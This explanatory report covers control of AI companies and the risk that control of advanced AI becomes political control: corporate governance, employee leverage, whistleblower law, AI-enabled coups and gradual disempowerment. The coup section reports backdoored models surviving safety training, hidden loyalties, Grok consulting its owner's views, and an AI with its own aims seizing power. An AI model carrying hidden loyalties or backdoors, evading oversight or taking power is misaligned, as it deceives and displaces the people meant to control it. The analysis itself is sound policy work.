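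Leading the Future has an easier task if it only wants to stop Congress from acting. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate", which means 41 senators can block it. Democrats will hold at least 55 seats in January, so they would need up to five Republicans, and then either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. A donor who has good relations with a few senators may therefore achieve more than one who wins several elections.

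Leading the Future wants a national law that overrides state laws, but under the same rule that law would also need 60 votes. Republicans will have no more than 45, so at least 15 Democrats would have to support it. If Congress does nothing, the laws of California and New York remain in place unless a court strikes them down. The group's donors would then have spent at least $54 million without replacing the state laws.

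Some of the group's funders have already pulled back. Ron Conway, the only named Democrat among them, said in October that he would not give again. Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Brockman had planned to donate another $25 million, as much as he had given earlier in the year, but withdrew the offer after the Bores race because so many OpenAI employees objected.

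## Who controls the company: founders, boards, investors and employees

OpenAI's employees had no formal say in Greg Brockman's political donations, but their objections cost Leading the Future $25 million. Formal authority over a company belongs to its shareholders, who elect a board of directors, and to the board, which appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. If that works, even a founder who runs a service that armies depend on answers to someone. Several founders have kept this structure but made sure that nobody can use it against them.

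### How a minority owner gets a majority of the votes

Dual-class shares give some owners more votes per share than others. Typically the founder's shares carry ten votes each and the shares on sale to the public carry one. Suppose that a founder owns a fraction f of the company, all of it in shares with k votes, and that everyone else has one vote per share. The founder's part of the total vote is then:

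kf / (kf + 1 − f)

Suppose a founder owns a fraction f of the company's shares, and each of those shares carries k votes while every other share carries one. The founder has a majority of the votes when kf is larger than 1 − f, or when f exceeds 1/(k + 1). With ten votes per share, the founder needs just over one-eleventh of the company, or about 9.1 per cent.

| Founder's share of the equity | Votes at one per share | Votes at ten per share |
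|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 34% |
| 9.1% | 9.1% | 50% |
| 13.6% | 13.6% | 61% |
| 20% | 20% | 71% |
| 40% | 40% | 87% |

The third row roughly matches Mark Zuckerberg's position at Meta in 2025. A proposal he opposes fails by 61 per cent to 39 even if every other shareholder supports it.

A founder can also gain a larger share of the votes without buying stock, because shares with extra votes usually lose them when sold. Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder holds 20 and early investors together hold another 20, all with ten votes per share, while the public holds 60 with one vote each. The founder has 200 of the 460 votes, or 43 per cent. If the early investors sell all their shares, those shares drop to one vote each, and the founder has 200 of 280 votes, or 71 per cent. Wang and Binnie (2026), in *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows*, report that voting power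 at Meta became concentrated in this way as early investors reduced their stakes.

### Checking the figures for SpaceX

One estimate gives Elon Musk about 79 per cent of SpaceX's votes with roughly 40 per cent of its equity. A version of that estimate appeared in The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026), two months before the company sold shares to the public. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) gives a higher final figure, about 83.6 per cent of the votes after the sale.

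The simple formula doesn't quite fit SpaceX, because Musk owns shares of both classes and other insiders also hold some of the ten-vote Class B shares. The prospectus gives enough detail to do the sum properly. In billions of shares, Musk has 0.849 of Class A and 5.219 of Class B, out of totals of 7.380 and 5.696:

equity = (0.849 + 5.219) / (7.380 + 5.696) ≈ 46.4%

votes = (0.849 + 10 × 5.219) / (7.380 + 10 × 5.696) ≈ 82.4%

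The result is about one percentage point below SpaceX's own figure for votes, perhaps because the company counts share options differently. An earlier filing gave Musk 42.5 per cent of the equity and 83.8 per cent of the votes, according to The Standard's *SpaceX IPO gives Musk sweeping power and curbs shareholder rights*. So 79 per cent of the votes looks too low on any of these counts, and 40 per cent of the equity looks somewhat too low.

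Musk's total vote matters less than the right of Class B holders to elect most of the board. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that these holders, voting as a separate class, elect 51 per cent of the directors, rounded up, which is five on a board of nine. They keep this right as long as any Class B share exists. Only they can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman. Lucian Bebchuk, a corporate governance scholar at Harvard, told Wang and Binnie that this is unusual, since controlling owners normally leave dismissal to the board and rely on their power to replace the board.

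This right lowers the stake Musk needs for control to well below 9.1 per cent. Other people own about 477 million Class B shares. If they kept them all, Musk would need just over 477 million to control the class, or 3.6 per cent of the whole company. He could sell more than nine-tenths of his holding and still choose most of the directors and block his own dismissal.

### Closing the courts to shareholders

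Shareholders who lose a vote can sometimes sue instead. Mint's *How SpaceX's IPO cements Elon Musk's grip on the company* reports that an investor with nine Tesla shares persuaded a Delaware court to cancel Musk's 2018 pay package. A higher court later restored it. SpaceX is a Texas company, and a 2025 Texas law lets it require shareholders to own 3 per cent of the company, alone or as a group, before they sue directors on its behalf. At the expected offer price of $135 a share, 3 per cent was worth about $53 billion.

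A shareholder who wants to put a proposal to a vote must also have held 3 per cent of the voting shares for six months and must canvass holders of at least 67 per cent of the votes. Musk has more than 80 per cent of the votes, so nobody can reach 67 per cent without canvassing him.

Overseers of large investment funds complained in a letter that SpaceX was sending all shareholder claims to binding arbitration, which they believed no major American company had done in a public offering (Fortune, 2026). Their description slightly simplifies SpaceX's filing, which combines mandatory arbitration with a rule making a specialist Texas court the exclusive forum for most internal disputes. The company also bans class actions, in which many investors sue together. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* expect challenges to the scheme and think it could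 backfire by leaving the company with an impractical number of separate arbitrations.

People who own no SpaceX shares also lose a source of information, because arbitration is usually private, whereas a lawsuit can make internal documents public. Most of what the public knows about Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon came out through litigation.

### The case for founder control

Founders usually defend these arrangements by saying that stock-market investors are impatient. A fund manager whose clients check results every quarter may want to cancel a project that will lose money for ten years, even if it would eventually make a profit. SpaceX's first three rockets failed, and a nervous board might have ended the program. The argument also applies to safety, because a chief executive whom investors cannot dismiss can hold back a profitable but dangerous AI model and keep their job when the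 share price falls.

Meta provides evidence both for and against founder control. Zuckerberg has spent more than $70 billion on virtual reality since 2020, with little to show for it so far, and by 2022 his investors were openly angry. He could ignore them, and mostly did, though he cut thousands of jobs that November. A company with ordinary shares would probably have dropped the project sooner. It is still uncertain whether that would have been wise, but Meta's shareholders could not stop him from spending their money.

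The argument is strongest for young companies, and SpaceX was already 24 years old when it listed. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste found that investors valued American dual-class companies more highly than similar single-class ones when they first listed, but that this premium disappeared on average within six to nine years. This suggests that a founder's special knowledge is worth a lot at first and less as the company matures. A clause that ended the extra votes after, for example, ten years would keep most of the benefit.

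Musk said in 2025 that he wanted more votes at Tesla to protect its AI work from activist investors, but that it should still be possible to remove him "if I go crazy". He has enough control of SpaceX to prevent his own removal there.

Investors bought SpaceX shares anyway. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, told The Standard that most fund managers would find it very hard not to buy, because SpaceX would be such a large part of the market that a manager without it could fall behind competitors. If she is right, the share price is a poor measure of whether investors approve of the company's governance.

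Even if shareholders regained their full rights, the public would not necessarily benefit. Shareholders want the company to do well, and Grant and Keohane saw little reason to expect them to object when it does so at outsiders' expense. Sometimes shareholders and the public want the same thing. Shareholder activists spent years trying to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and in August 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns on the subject, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. If Zuckerberg had listened to the activists, both the company and the children would have benefited. But a SpaceX shareholder has no financial reason to care whether Ukrainian drone crews get a satellite signal, unless the publicity hurts sales.

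### A founder without extra votes

Jensen Huang co-founded the chipmaker Nvidia in 1993 and led it until 12 November 2026, when he resigned as chief executive and left the board. He owned about 3.61 per cent of the company, according to Onmanorama's *Nvidia CEO and co-founder Jensen Huang steps down* (2026), and his shares carried no extra votes. If each of his shares had carried ten votes and every other share one, he would have held about 27 per cent of the votes, and he would have needed about 27 votes per share for a majority.

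Earlier that month, Nvidia's independent directors had begun an investigation after press reports about Huang's personal conduct raised security concerns, though the board said it still had confidence in him. After further reports, the board met on 11 November to consider removing him, according to one unnamed person familiar with the matter. He resigned the next day. The board made the finance chief, Colette Kress, interim chief executive and appointed the company's first chair, as Hindustan Times' *Nvidia names CFO Colette Kress interim CEO after Jensen Huang's resignation* reports.

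According to Engadget's *Jensen Huang is out as NVIDIA CEO*, Huang formally resigned with immediate effect, so nobody can be sure that the directors would have voted him out. But he could not have outvoted them, and he must have known it. The directors had a reason to hesitate, since Nvidia's shares fell by more than 10 per cent in early trading on the news. They still accepted the departure of a man many people regarded as irreplaceable, at a company worth more than $4 trillion. If Musk faced similar allegations, SpaceX's board could investigate and criticise him, but it could not remove him without his own vote.

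But the directors were protecting Nvidia. A board may act quickly over a chief executive's conduct and still do nothing about how the company's products affect outsiders.

### How OpenAI's board lost to its staff

When OpenAI's directors tried to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, they had every formal advantage. OpenAI was then a charity that controlled a profit-making subsidiary, and the charity's board owed its duty to humanity, not to investors. Altman owned no shares. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board and almost no warning.

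On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors removed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but giving no examples. Brockman, who lost the chairmanship at the same time, resigned in protest. By Monday, Microsoft had offered both men jobs running a new AI laboratory and said that their colleagues could join them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move there unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it too, although as a director he had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier. Altman was back in charge by Wednesday, and only one of the four directors who had removed him stayed on the board.

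The directors still had the legal right to refuse. But most of OpenAI's value lay in its employees' knowledge, and Microsoft already had rights to use OpenAI's technology. If the staff had left, the board would have controlled a charity with little to govern. The employees also had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, was unlikely to go ahead without Altman.

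Altman's dismissal from OpenAI might have gone differently if the directors had explained their reasons. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left the board, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly withheld information and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Employees might have been less sure whom to support if they had heard this at the time. An outside law firm that reviewed the dismissal concluded that the board had acted because trust had broken down, rather than out of concern about product safety, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

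Neither Altman nor Huang had extra votes, so voting power cannot explain why Altman came back and Huang did not. Altman's staff were prepared to leave with him, and a rich company was ready to hire them all.

### The OpenAI Foundation and Musk's lawsuit

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a kind of company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation still controls the company because it has special rights to appoint and remove the company's directors, as SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) explains.

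The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states, negotiated conditions before allowing OpenAI's restructuring. One lets the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee stop the company from releasing a model. Another requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not profit, when deciding questions of safety and security.

These are considerable powers, but when the new structure began, nearly every member of the Foundation's board, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The main exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. Two boards with nearly the same members are unlikely to disagree often. The Foundation's board also chooses its own successors, so the public it is supposed to serve has no vote on who joins it.

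Musk, who helped fund OpenAI in its early years and later founded a competitor, sued for up to $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that he had sued too late. Claims for breach of a charitable trust expire after three years, and claims for unjust enrichment after two. The jury's role was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed both claims as "untimely", as Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reports. An antitrust claim remained open, and Musk said he would appeal.

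No court has decided whether OpenAI's leaders betrayed the charity's purpose. Musk was a questionable defender of that purpose because he would have gained from a weaker OpenAI, but few other people could have brought the case. Members of the public generally have no right to sue a charity for abandoning its mission and must rely on an attorney general to do so. The trial did at least make public some records that outsiders would not otherwise have read, including journals Brockman kept about his work.

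### Anthropic's trust and its seven founders

Anthropic divides control between a trust and its founders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single Class T share, which carries no right to profits but lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. A second special share, Class F, carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. It belongs to Founder LLC, in which each of the seven founders has one vote, according to Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO*.

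People who bought shares when Anthropic listed on 19 November therefore cannot elect any director against the founders' wishes. The founders also own ordinary shares, which give each of them a further 1.6 per cent of the votes, as Financial Express calculates from the prospectus. Together they have about 61 per cent of the votes, the same as Zuckerberg has at Meta. But Zuckerberg can cast his votes alone, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, needs three of the other six founders to agree before he can direct the Class F share.

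The trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to rely on the directors it appoints, and replace them if they refused. The reported terms also don't give the trust its own veto over a new model, so it is weaker in that respect than OpenAI's safety committee. But the trust is more independent of management, at least on paper, because OpenAI's chief executive sits on the board of the body that oversees him.

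| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses its members | Its existing board | Its existing trustees, under rules published in 2023 |
| Which company directors it appoints | All | A majority |
| Can it stop a model's release? | Yes, through its safety committee | Only through the directors it appoints |
| Who could end its control | Its own board, subject to the state attorneys general | A large majority of shareholders, if the 2023 rules still apply |

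The last row matters most for the trust. In 2023, Anthropic said that a sufficiently large majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If such a rule survived the listing, and the founders' special share counts in the vote, investors would need the founders' support to weaken the trust, and the founders could try to weaken it if enough investors joined them.

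Once most of Anthropic's founders have left and the Class F share has lapsed, its directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so that a hostile buyer could not replace them all at once, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. That would help protect the company's mission from a takeover, but it would also make poor directors harder to replace. In the meantime, the trust's power to elect most of the board exempts Anthropic from some of Nasdaq's rules on independent directors. The company is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister, on the committee that helps select directors.

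No serious dispute has tested whether the trust could defeat the founders. Its trustees would face the same danger as OpenAI's directors did in 2023, since the founders could leave and much of the staff might follow.

### What employees can stop

The employees who got Sam Altman reinstated at OpenAI defeated its board, the one body that was supposed to put the public first. Employees are a strong check on management or a board when they are hard to replace and mostly agree, but they may not side with the public.

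In 2018, Google's employees could at least claim to have some control over the company. Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI, under a programme called Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a letter saying that Google should not be "in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google said that it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out work on weapons.

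The Pentagon lost little when Google left Project Maven. Other companies, including Palantir, took over the work, and Maven grew into one of the American armed forces' main AI programmes. Google dismissed about 50 employees in 2024 after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and in February 2025 it removed the commitment on weapons from its AI principles. The workers had changed what Google did for about seven years, which is more than most shareholder resolutions achieve, but they could not hold the company to its commitment once management felt confident enough to drop it.

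"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026, addressed the speed of AI development across the industry. A single company can drop a contract if its employees demand it, but it can do little to slow the industry alone, so such a letter needs to persuade governments or several companies at once. Its signatories have real leverage over their own managers only if they seem prepared to quit.

Employees' financial interests can also discourage them from speaking out. Much of their pay often comes in shares, so a scandal that lowers the company's value costs them money. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and threatened to take back shares already earned by anyone who refused. It dropped the practice within days of a report by the news site Vox. The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter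 asking for a right to warn the public about the risks of AI.

### Whom whistleblower laws protect

An employee who reports wrongdoing can tell outsiders that something has happened, which is the information they most often lack. But most American whistleblower protections depend on the employer having broken a law, and many practices that worry AI researchers, such as releasing a model after hurried tests, may be legal.

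California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. Since January 2026, it has prohibited AI developers from punishing certain employees who warn the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report such dangers inside the company.

The law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks, so an ordinary engineer who finds a problem may not qualify. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The law applies to AI models, so it would not help the SpaceX engineers who reportedly carried out the Kherson order. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill in May 2025 that would protect a wider range of people who report dangers from AI.

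Whistleblower law protects investors better than it protects the public. Federal law protects employees of listed companies who report securities fraud, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can pay a whistleblower between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects in a large case. An engineer could therefore receive a large award for showing that a developer lied to shareholders about a model, but California's SB 53 offers at most a remedy against retaliation to an engineer who shows that the model is dangerous.

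## How control of advanced AI could become political control

Employees can restrain a company's leaders by threatening to resign, because the company needs their labour. Rulers depend on other people too. A president who tries to stay in office illegally needs soldiers to control the streets and officials to carry out orders, and any of them may refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing the work of the people who might refuse.

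This argument is about losing constitutional government, whereas the disputes over Starlink and Claude were about the terms of a service. It is also much more speculative, because it depends mostly on AI systems that do not exist yet.

### Why rulers need people who can refuse

On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers and police officers carried out their orders slowly or half-heartedly, and enough legislators got into the building to vote against the decree within hours. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office four months later, partly credited the troops' reluctance for that vote.

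In Chile in 1973, the armed forces made the opposite choice. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) recounts that President Salvador Allende's coalition had won 44 per cent of the vote six months earlier, but that he could do little once the military turned against him. In both countries, the outcome depended heavily on what soldiers were willing to do.

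The argument about AI starts from the premise that taking or keeping power illegally requires the cooperation of many people. AI that could replace soldiers, officials and researchers would make their cooperation less necessary, and it would obey whoever controlled it unless somebody had designed it not to. A small group in control of enough AI could therefore rule against the wishes of almost everyone else. Dario Amodei of Anthropic similarly worries that, with too few "fingers on the button", a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's help.

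The step about obedience can be challenged, because AI can also refuse orders. A developer could train a model to refuse plainly unlawful orders, and every copy would then do so, whereas a general can usually find some soldiers who will comply. But customers don't always want models that refuse. The D.C. Circuit's majority counted Claude's past refusals of government tasks among its reasons for upholding the Pentagon's action against Anthropic. If armies penalise suppliers for such refusals, suppliers will tend to build models that obey.

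### Loyal AI, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

Davidson and his co-authors identify three things that would make it easier to seize power. One is AI that is loyal to a few leaders rather than to the law. A ministry today employs thousands of people with their own views about what the law allows. If it replaced most of them with AI that simply followed the minister's instructions, the minister would gain power that no legislature had granted. This could happen without anyone planning it, because most customers want software that does what they tell it to do.

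An AI model could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve everyone while secretly favouring one person or group. There is no public evidence of a commercial model with a secret political loyalty, but the idea has some technical basis. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic researchers deliberately gave language models a hidden harmful behaviour and found that standard safety training did not reliably remove it. A cruder kind of favouritism has already appeared by accident. In July 2025, users noticed that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions, and xAI changed the model's instructions. Users caught this because they could see the searches, and they would be much less likely to catch favouritism that a developer had tried to hide.

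The third is exclusive access to AI that is much more capable than anyone else's. Developers always have some exclusive access because they use their models before releasing them, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Open-weight models trail the best released models by several months, so they are even further behind the models that leading developers use internally.

### What each route to power requires

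Control of advanced AI could become political control in several ways. A summary of Wiblin's interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (2025) distinguishes military coups from takeovers by private groups that build their own armed force and by elected leaders who use AI to dismantle checks on their power. For private control of technology, it is more useful to distinguish a company acting alone from one acting with a head of government, and to add a third case, the gradual and unplanned transfer of decisions.

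| | Company alone | Company with a head of government | Gradual transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone intend to take power? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Must one company be far ahead of its rivals? | Yes | No, if it is ahead of the leader's domestic opponents | No |
| Must AI replace soldiers? | Yes | Only those who would refuse | No |
| Must AI replace officials? | Yes, in order to govern | Yes, in important posts | Yes, widely |
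| Who has to fail to stop it? | The whole state | Courts, legislators and dissenting officials | Voters and institutions, over many years |

### A company acting alone

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei listed the actors he feared might misuse AI to seize power, in order of severity. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, then democracies with advanced AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres. He put AI companies fourth, which he admitted was "somewhat awkward to say" as the CEO of one. These companies control data centres and frontier models, know best how to use them, and in some cases are in daily contact with hundreds of millions of people.

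Amodei also gives the main reason to doubt that a company could do this alone: it lacks a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. Much of what it would need is illegal or would look extremely suspicious. A company that began collecting weapons would attract attention long before it could fight an army, and police could still arrest its executives. A founder whom nobody can dismiss, as at SpaceX, would face less resistance inside the company but just as much outside it. Amodei thinks a company could more feasibly use its products to manipulate its users, and he asks the public to watch for that.

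He doubts that ordinary corporate governance can deal with these risks, because its purpose is to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud. He suggests that companies might publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, not to let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability, and not to use their products for propaganda. But companies could later drop these promises. A month after he published the essay, Anthropic dropped its earlier promise to pause development.

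Amodei's warning about AI companies is more credible because it goes against his own company's interest. His ranking goes against that interest less, since it treats three kinds of government as greater threats than AI companies, and his first recommendation, to stop selling advanced chips to China, would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The ranking may still be right, because a government that already has an army and a secret police needs far less help from AI to take political control than a company does.

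### Could AI research give one company a lasting lead?

A company acting alone would need an enormous lead. The usual explanation of how it could get one is that AI will help build better AI, which will then help even more. Amodei calls the result a "runaway advantage".

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on AI's role in building AI. It rated its research and development on a scale created by Epoch AI and described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026). The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. None of the work reached AL5. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings from internal records such as Slack messages,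 so the figures are only a rough guide.

AI can lead more of the work without making progress much faster. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

METR reached a higher figure in November, after more than two months of access to the company's data and staff. It found that Anthropic was improving its models nearly twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, the figure was 1.9. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI. On those numbers, AI alone would have raised the pace to about:

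1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

This is still less than double, so METR's finding does not contradict what Anthropic said in August. Both figures are very uncertain. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR thought most useful. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that explaining the cause of the acceleration would risk giving competitors a roadmap. If he is right, competitors could copy at least some of what Anthropic is doing, and part of its advantage depends on secrecy. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had already warned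 that public evidence on automated AI research came almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases. That makes it hard to detect or rule out an extreme acceleration.

Anthropic also still needs its staff. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* (2026) reports that the hours worked by its AI agents overtook those worked by people in March 2026, but that the agents spend about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. Researchers in such demand can still threaten to leave. That leverage may shrink. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026) describes an Anthropic scenario in which a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. More than 700 employees signed the letter that defeated OpenAI's board, and a chief executive with a staff of 100 would have far fewer people to win over or replace.

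### Why close rivals may not be enough

Rankings of AI companies do not yet support the claim in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) that AI's compounding advantages "systematically eliminate competition over time". In March 2026, four American companies were within 25 points of one another on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Anthropic had 1,503 points, OpenAI 1,481 and the Chinese company DeepSeek 1,424. Under the chess rating formula behind such scores, voters would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53 per cent of the time and to DeepSeek's about 61 per cent.

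These rankings cover only models that the public can try, and they measure how well a model pleases voters, not how well it does research or breaks into computers. Like open-weight models, any other rival can stay the same number of months behind the leader yet fall further behind in capability if progress speeds up. With a lag of four months, the leader is twice as capable if capability doubles every four months, four times as capable if it doubles every two months, and sixteen times as capable if it doubles every month. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the same point about economies, where a small initial lead becomes proportionally larger if growth keeps accelerating, even when everyone is on the same growth path.

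This route to political control depends on the acceleration continuing, and one speedup at one company does not show that it will. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion. The leader would also have to turn its advantage into lasting power before the others caught up, and better software alone would not give it an army or control of a government.

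### A company allied with a head of government

A head of government already has an army, legal authority and an election victory, which a company lacks. The company can supply AI to do what officials or soldiers might refuse to do. Amodei notes that democracies have safeguards against using their armed forces on their own people, but that AI could get around those safeguards because it needs so few people to operate.

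Close competition between companies gives much less protection here. The leader only needs better AI than judges, journalists and opposition parties have, so it doesn't matter if a laboratory abroad has something equally good. Amodei makes this point about rival powers, each of which could repress its own population even if none could conquer the others.

Musk's months in the Trump administration and his quarrel with Trump show that a technology owner and a president can join forces, but that such an alliance can end quickly. The Pentagon's demand that contracts allow "all lawful uses" is unremarkable while courts and Congress decide what is lawful. But during an attempt to seize power, the president's own lawyers would probably decide first, and a supplier that had given up its right to object would have little basis for refusing.

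Some sceptics reply that robots are far behind software. An automated army needs factories, ammunition, spare parts and repairs, and the people who provide them could refuse to help. Ukraine has shown how much drones can do, but Amodei acknowledges that they are not yet fully autonomous. Ukraine's experience in October also showed that whoever controls the network can disrupt a force that depends on it. These are strong reasons to doubt that a company could build its own army quickly, but they matter less for a president, who starts with human soldiers and has to replace only the units that might disobey. Much of the other work, such as sorting through surveillance data to find opponents, needs no robots.

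Leaders who tried this would also be taking a serious risk. A commenter in *AI-enabled coups*, an online discussion of the report, argues that plotters would have to trust their AI and could not easily use people to supervise it, which would make it easier for an AI with its own aims to take power instead. This risk might deter a cautious leader, but people who attempt coups are not usually cautious.

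### Losing control without a coup

Public control could also weaken without anyone trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture through many small steps, without a hostile AI or a single major breakthrough. Institutions have to take account of ordinary people partly because employers need workers, who can strike, and governments need taxpayers and officials. If AI does most of the work and its owners pay most of the tax, a government has less reason to listen to everyone else. Some political scientists make a similar argument about states that depend on oil revenue.

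Each step in handing work to AI may be sensible. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents working at any one time on its main internal platform. An automated system flags about 100,000 records of their activity each week for further automated review, and people look at about 50 of the most serious, or one in 2,000, according to Mint. No staff could read all the flagged records, so the company has good reason to let AI choose. But its employees see only what the AI has selected. A tax office or court that worked this way would give its AI supplier a great deal of influence over decisions that the supplier had never asked to make.

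Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that delegation alone is not disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system and institutions that can change the arrangement. The loss of human influence becomes permanent only when there is no realistic way to restore it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. Progress may stall, and people may resist. American voters rejected data centres in nearly every ballot measure in November 2026, and Schleswig-Holstein moved its email away from Microsoft.

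Schleswig-Holstein, though, still had staff who knew how to run an email system. An office that has used AI to decide benefit claims for fifteen years may have no staff left who can decide them without it, and its managers may not notice until they want to change supplier. The danger therefore depends more on whether an institution can still take decisions back than on how many it hands over.

### What 272 experts thought

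Between September and November 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 risks from AI. Their *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. All three rounds were completed by 214 people. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years.

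The study defined power centralisation as "AI-driven concentration of power and resources within certain entities or groups", especially those with powerful AI, leading to unfairly shared benefits and greater inequality. The experts rated its average severity without new precautions at 3.47 out of 5, the fourth highest. The three risks above it all scored 3.49, so its exact rank means little. The experts gave it an 18 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 12 to 25 per cent. They thought practical, affordable precautions would reduce this to 11 per cent. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the whole list, 23.5 per cent included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks.

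The 18 per cent estimate covers much more than the chance of a coup. The definition includes economic inequality, and the catastrophic level covers anything from irreversible authoritarian rule to a financial loss of $100 billion, which is less than Meta plans to spend on buildings and equipment this year. The panellists were specialists in AI risk, who may worry more than other experts, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The panel also disagreed more about power centralisation than about risks such as cybercrime, where past cases offer some guidance.

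The study is better evidence that informed people take the problem seriously than that a catastrophe is likely. Concentration alone does not lead to catastrophe, and Sienicki and Sienicki argue that evidence for one step toward catastrophe does not support the whole path. Anyone who predicts permanent rule by a company or its political ally has to explain why courts, voters, employees and rival companies would all fail to reverse it.

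However, these safeguards may fail together. Saeri and colleagues warn that competition discourages developers from taking precautions and tempts them to press governments for weaker rules. The experts had assigned most of the responsibility for preventing harm to those same developers and governments.

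## What governments can require, inspect and compel

Governments have more legal tools for preventing such harm than they had a year ago. A tool's usefulness depends on what outsiders learn from it, who can demand answers, what penalties a company faces for a breach and how quickly the tool works. Speed matters more for AI than for most industries because harm can happen quickly. For example, the attack on Hugging Face was over in three days.

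### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union has the broadest powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models through its AI Office. They all must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). They must have outside experts test these models, report serious incidents and tell the Commission when they know they are developing such a model.

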